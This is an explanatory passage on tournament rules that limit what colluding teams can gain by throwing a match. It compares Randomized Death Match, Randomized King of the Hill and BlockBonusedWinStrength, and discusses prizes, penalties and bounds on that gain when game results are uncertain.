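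Ding and colleagues lowered λ to 2. Their rule, BlockBonusedWinStrength, also scores teams by their wins and the wins of the teams they beat. It then adds a bonus for any team that beat an opponent with exactly one loss, since that team alone keeps its opponent from being unbeaten and could give it the title by losing on purpose. When nobody is unbeaten, at most three teams have exactly one loss, so the rule needs only a few different bonuses. Ding and colleagues prove the bound by checking how the bonuses change when one result is reversed. This rule cannot achieve a λ below 2, so achieving λ = 1 for any number of teams would require a different rule.

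The table applies several rules to the four-team league. Randomized King of the Hill, which Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues introduced, repeatedly picks one of the remaining teams at random. If no other remaining team has beaten it, it wins. Otherwise, it is eliminated along with every team it has beaten. Percentages are rounded.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Joint gain if D loses to A | Gain divided by D's sacrifice |
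|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most wins, ties by lot | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50 points | D gives up nothing |
| Random bracket | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 33 points | D gives up nothing |
| Randomized Death Match | 50% | 28% | 6% | 17% | 33 points | 2 |
| Randomized King of the Hill | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25 points | 1 |
| BlockBonusedWinStrength | 44% | 20% | 9% | 27% | 29 points | 1.1 |

Randomized King of the Hill looks best here, but for other results the λ it needs grows with the number of teams.

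### Which measure to use

Ding and colleagues showed that the selfishness measure is formally the strictest of the three. A rule that satisfies it for some λ also limits the factor to 1 + λ and the gain to λ/(1 + λ). But these limits are loose. For λ = 2, they allow a factor of 3 and a gain of two-thirds, much more than Randomized Death Match allows.

In the large leagues that Ding and colleagues use to show that their rule needs λ = 2, collusion raises the pair's joint chance of winning from about 42 per cent to 100. Two teams with the same owner might care only about that total, so they would collude to gain the extra 58 or so percentage points. Under Randomized Death Match they could never gain more than 33. Randomized Death Match is therefore the better choice if organisers expect that kind of collusion, while the new rule suits competitions in which each team mostly wants the title for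 itself.

### A champion chosen partly by lot

The most obvious objection to these rules is that chance helps to pick the champion. In the four-team league, B beats C and the only team that C beats, yet C wins the title one time in 18 under Randomized Death Match. Condorcet consistency doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when a team is unbeaten. Under Randomized King of the Hill, a team can't win the title if another team beats both it and every team it beats.

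Protecting against selfish collusion can require a rule to allow even stranger champions. In the 20-team league where D beats only A, BlockBonusedWinStrength gives D about a 21 per cent chance of the title after one win and 18 defeats. The rule has to make that win valuable to D, because otherwise D would not hesitate to sell it. Supporters seem very unlikely to accept this result.

A random bracket is much easier to accept, because cups with an open draw are common and the champion still has to win every game it plays. Organisers could also run Randomized Death Match as a real competition, drawing each game after the previous one ends. It would take only n − 1 games, but some teams might play several in a row while others waited until the end. Two teams would also know when they were about to meet, and might then gain far more than a third by colluding, because the limit is an average over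 all the draws still possible.

Altman and Kleinberg suggest that organisers could divide a prize according to each team's chance of winning instead of holding a lottery. The random-game rule then becomes a fixed payment for each win. Two teams that fix their game would only move one payment from one to the other, so they could not increase their total prize money. But this does not decide who gets the trophy, which teams may want more than the money.

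### Prizes, payments and penalties

Most of this work assumes that the title is the only prize. The pairs at the 2012 Olympics wanted an easier route to a medal, and West Germany and Austria wanted to reach the next round, so neither case fits the model exactly.

Dale, Fielding and colleagues (2022), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules with Multiple Prizes*, extended it to rules that rank all the teams and pay a prize for each place. Evenly spaced prizes, one of their examples, can remove the gain from a throw. For three teams, these would be 1, ½ and 0. If a beats b, b beats c, c beats a, and the teams draw lots for the places, any pair expects prizes worth 1 in total. If a throws its game to b, then b finishes first, c second and a last, and the pair still gets 1. With prizes of 100, 20 and 0, the same throw raises the pair's expected total from 80 to 100. The more first place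 pays relative to the other places, the more a pair can gain from fixing its game.

The models also leave out the payments that make collusion worthwhile for the loser. Measuring joint chances assumes that the two teams can somehow share the gain, and λ summarises whatever makes sharing difficult, but neither describes how the teams reach a deal or what happens if one breaks it. The omission of outside money is a bigger gap. If a gambler pays a team more to lose than the title is worth to it, reducing its partner's gain will not stop it from losing on purpose. Schneider and colleagues accept that no tournament design can prevent match-fixing for gambling profits.

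Even when no gamblers are involved, the best rules need penalties. If a title is worth 3 million to either team, a gain of one-third is worth 1 million to the pair. If organisers catch one fix in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. Under a rule that lets a pair gain almost the whole title, the penalty would have to be about 30 million. Schneider and colleagues conclude that penalties might have to be comparable in value to an Olympic gold medal, which can make an athlete's career.

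### When the results are uncertain

The one-third limit holds even if the pair knows every other result in advance. Uncertainty about those results can't raise the limit, because the pair's expected gain is then an average over possible sets of results, and the limit holds for each set.

Uncertainty can also lower the limit considerably. Ding and Weinberg assume that results are independent and that no team wins any game with a probability above ½ + ε. Under both the random bracket and Randomized Death Match, a pair can then gain at most

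ε/3 + 2ε²/3

and no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee less. With ε = ½, results may be certain and the formula gives one-third. If no team has more than a 75 per cent chance in any game, the limit is 12.5 percentage points, and if no team has more than 60 per cent, it is 4.

The fall is steep because a team that gets past its partner still has to beat everyone else on its route, and if all the games are close, its partner would have had nearly the same chance of doing so. But the formula depends on the most one-sided game in the competition. If one favourite has a 95 per cent chance of beating one weak opponent, the guaranteed limit goes back up to 28.5 points, even if every other game is close.
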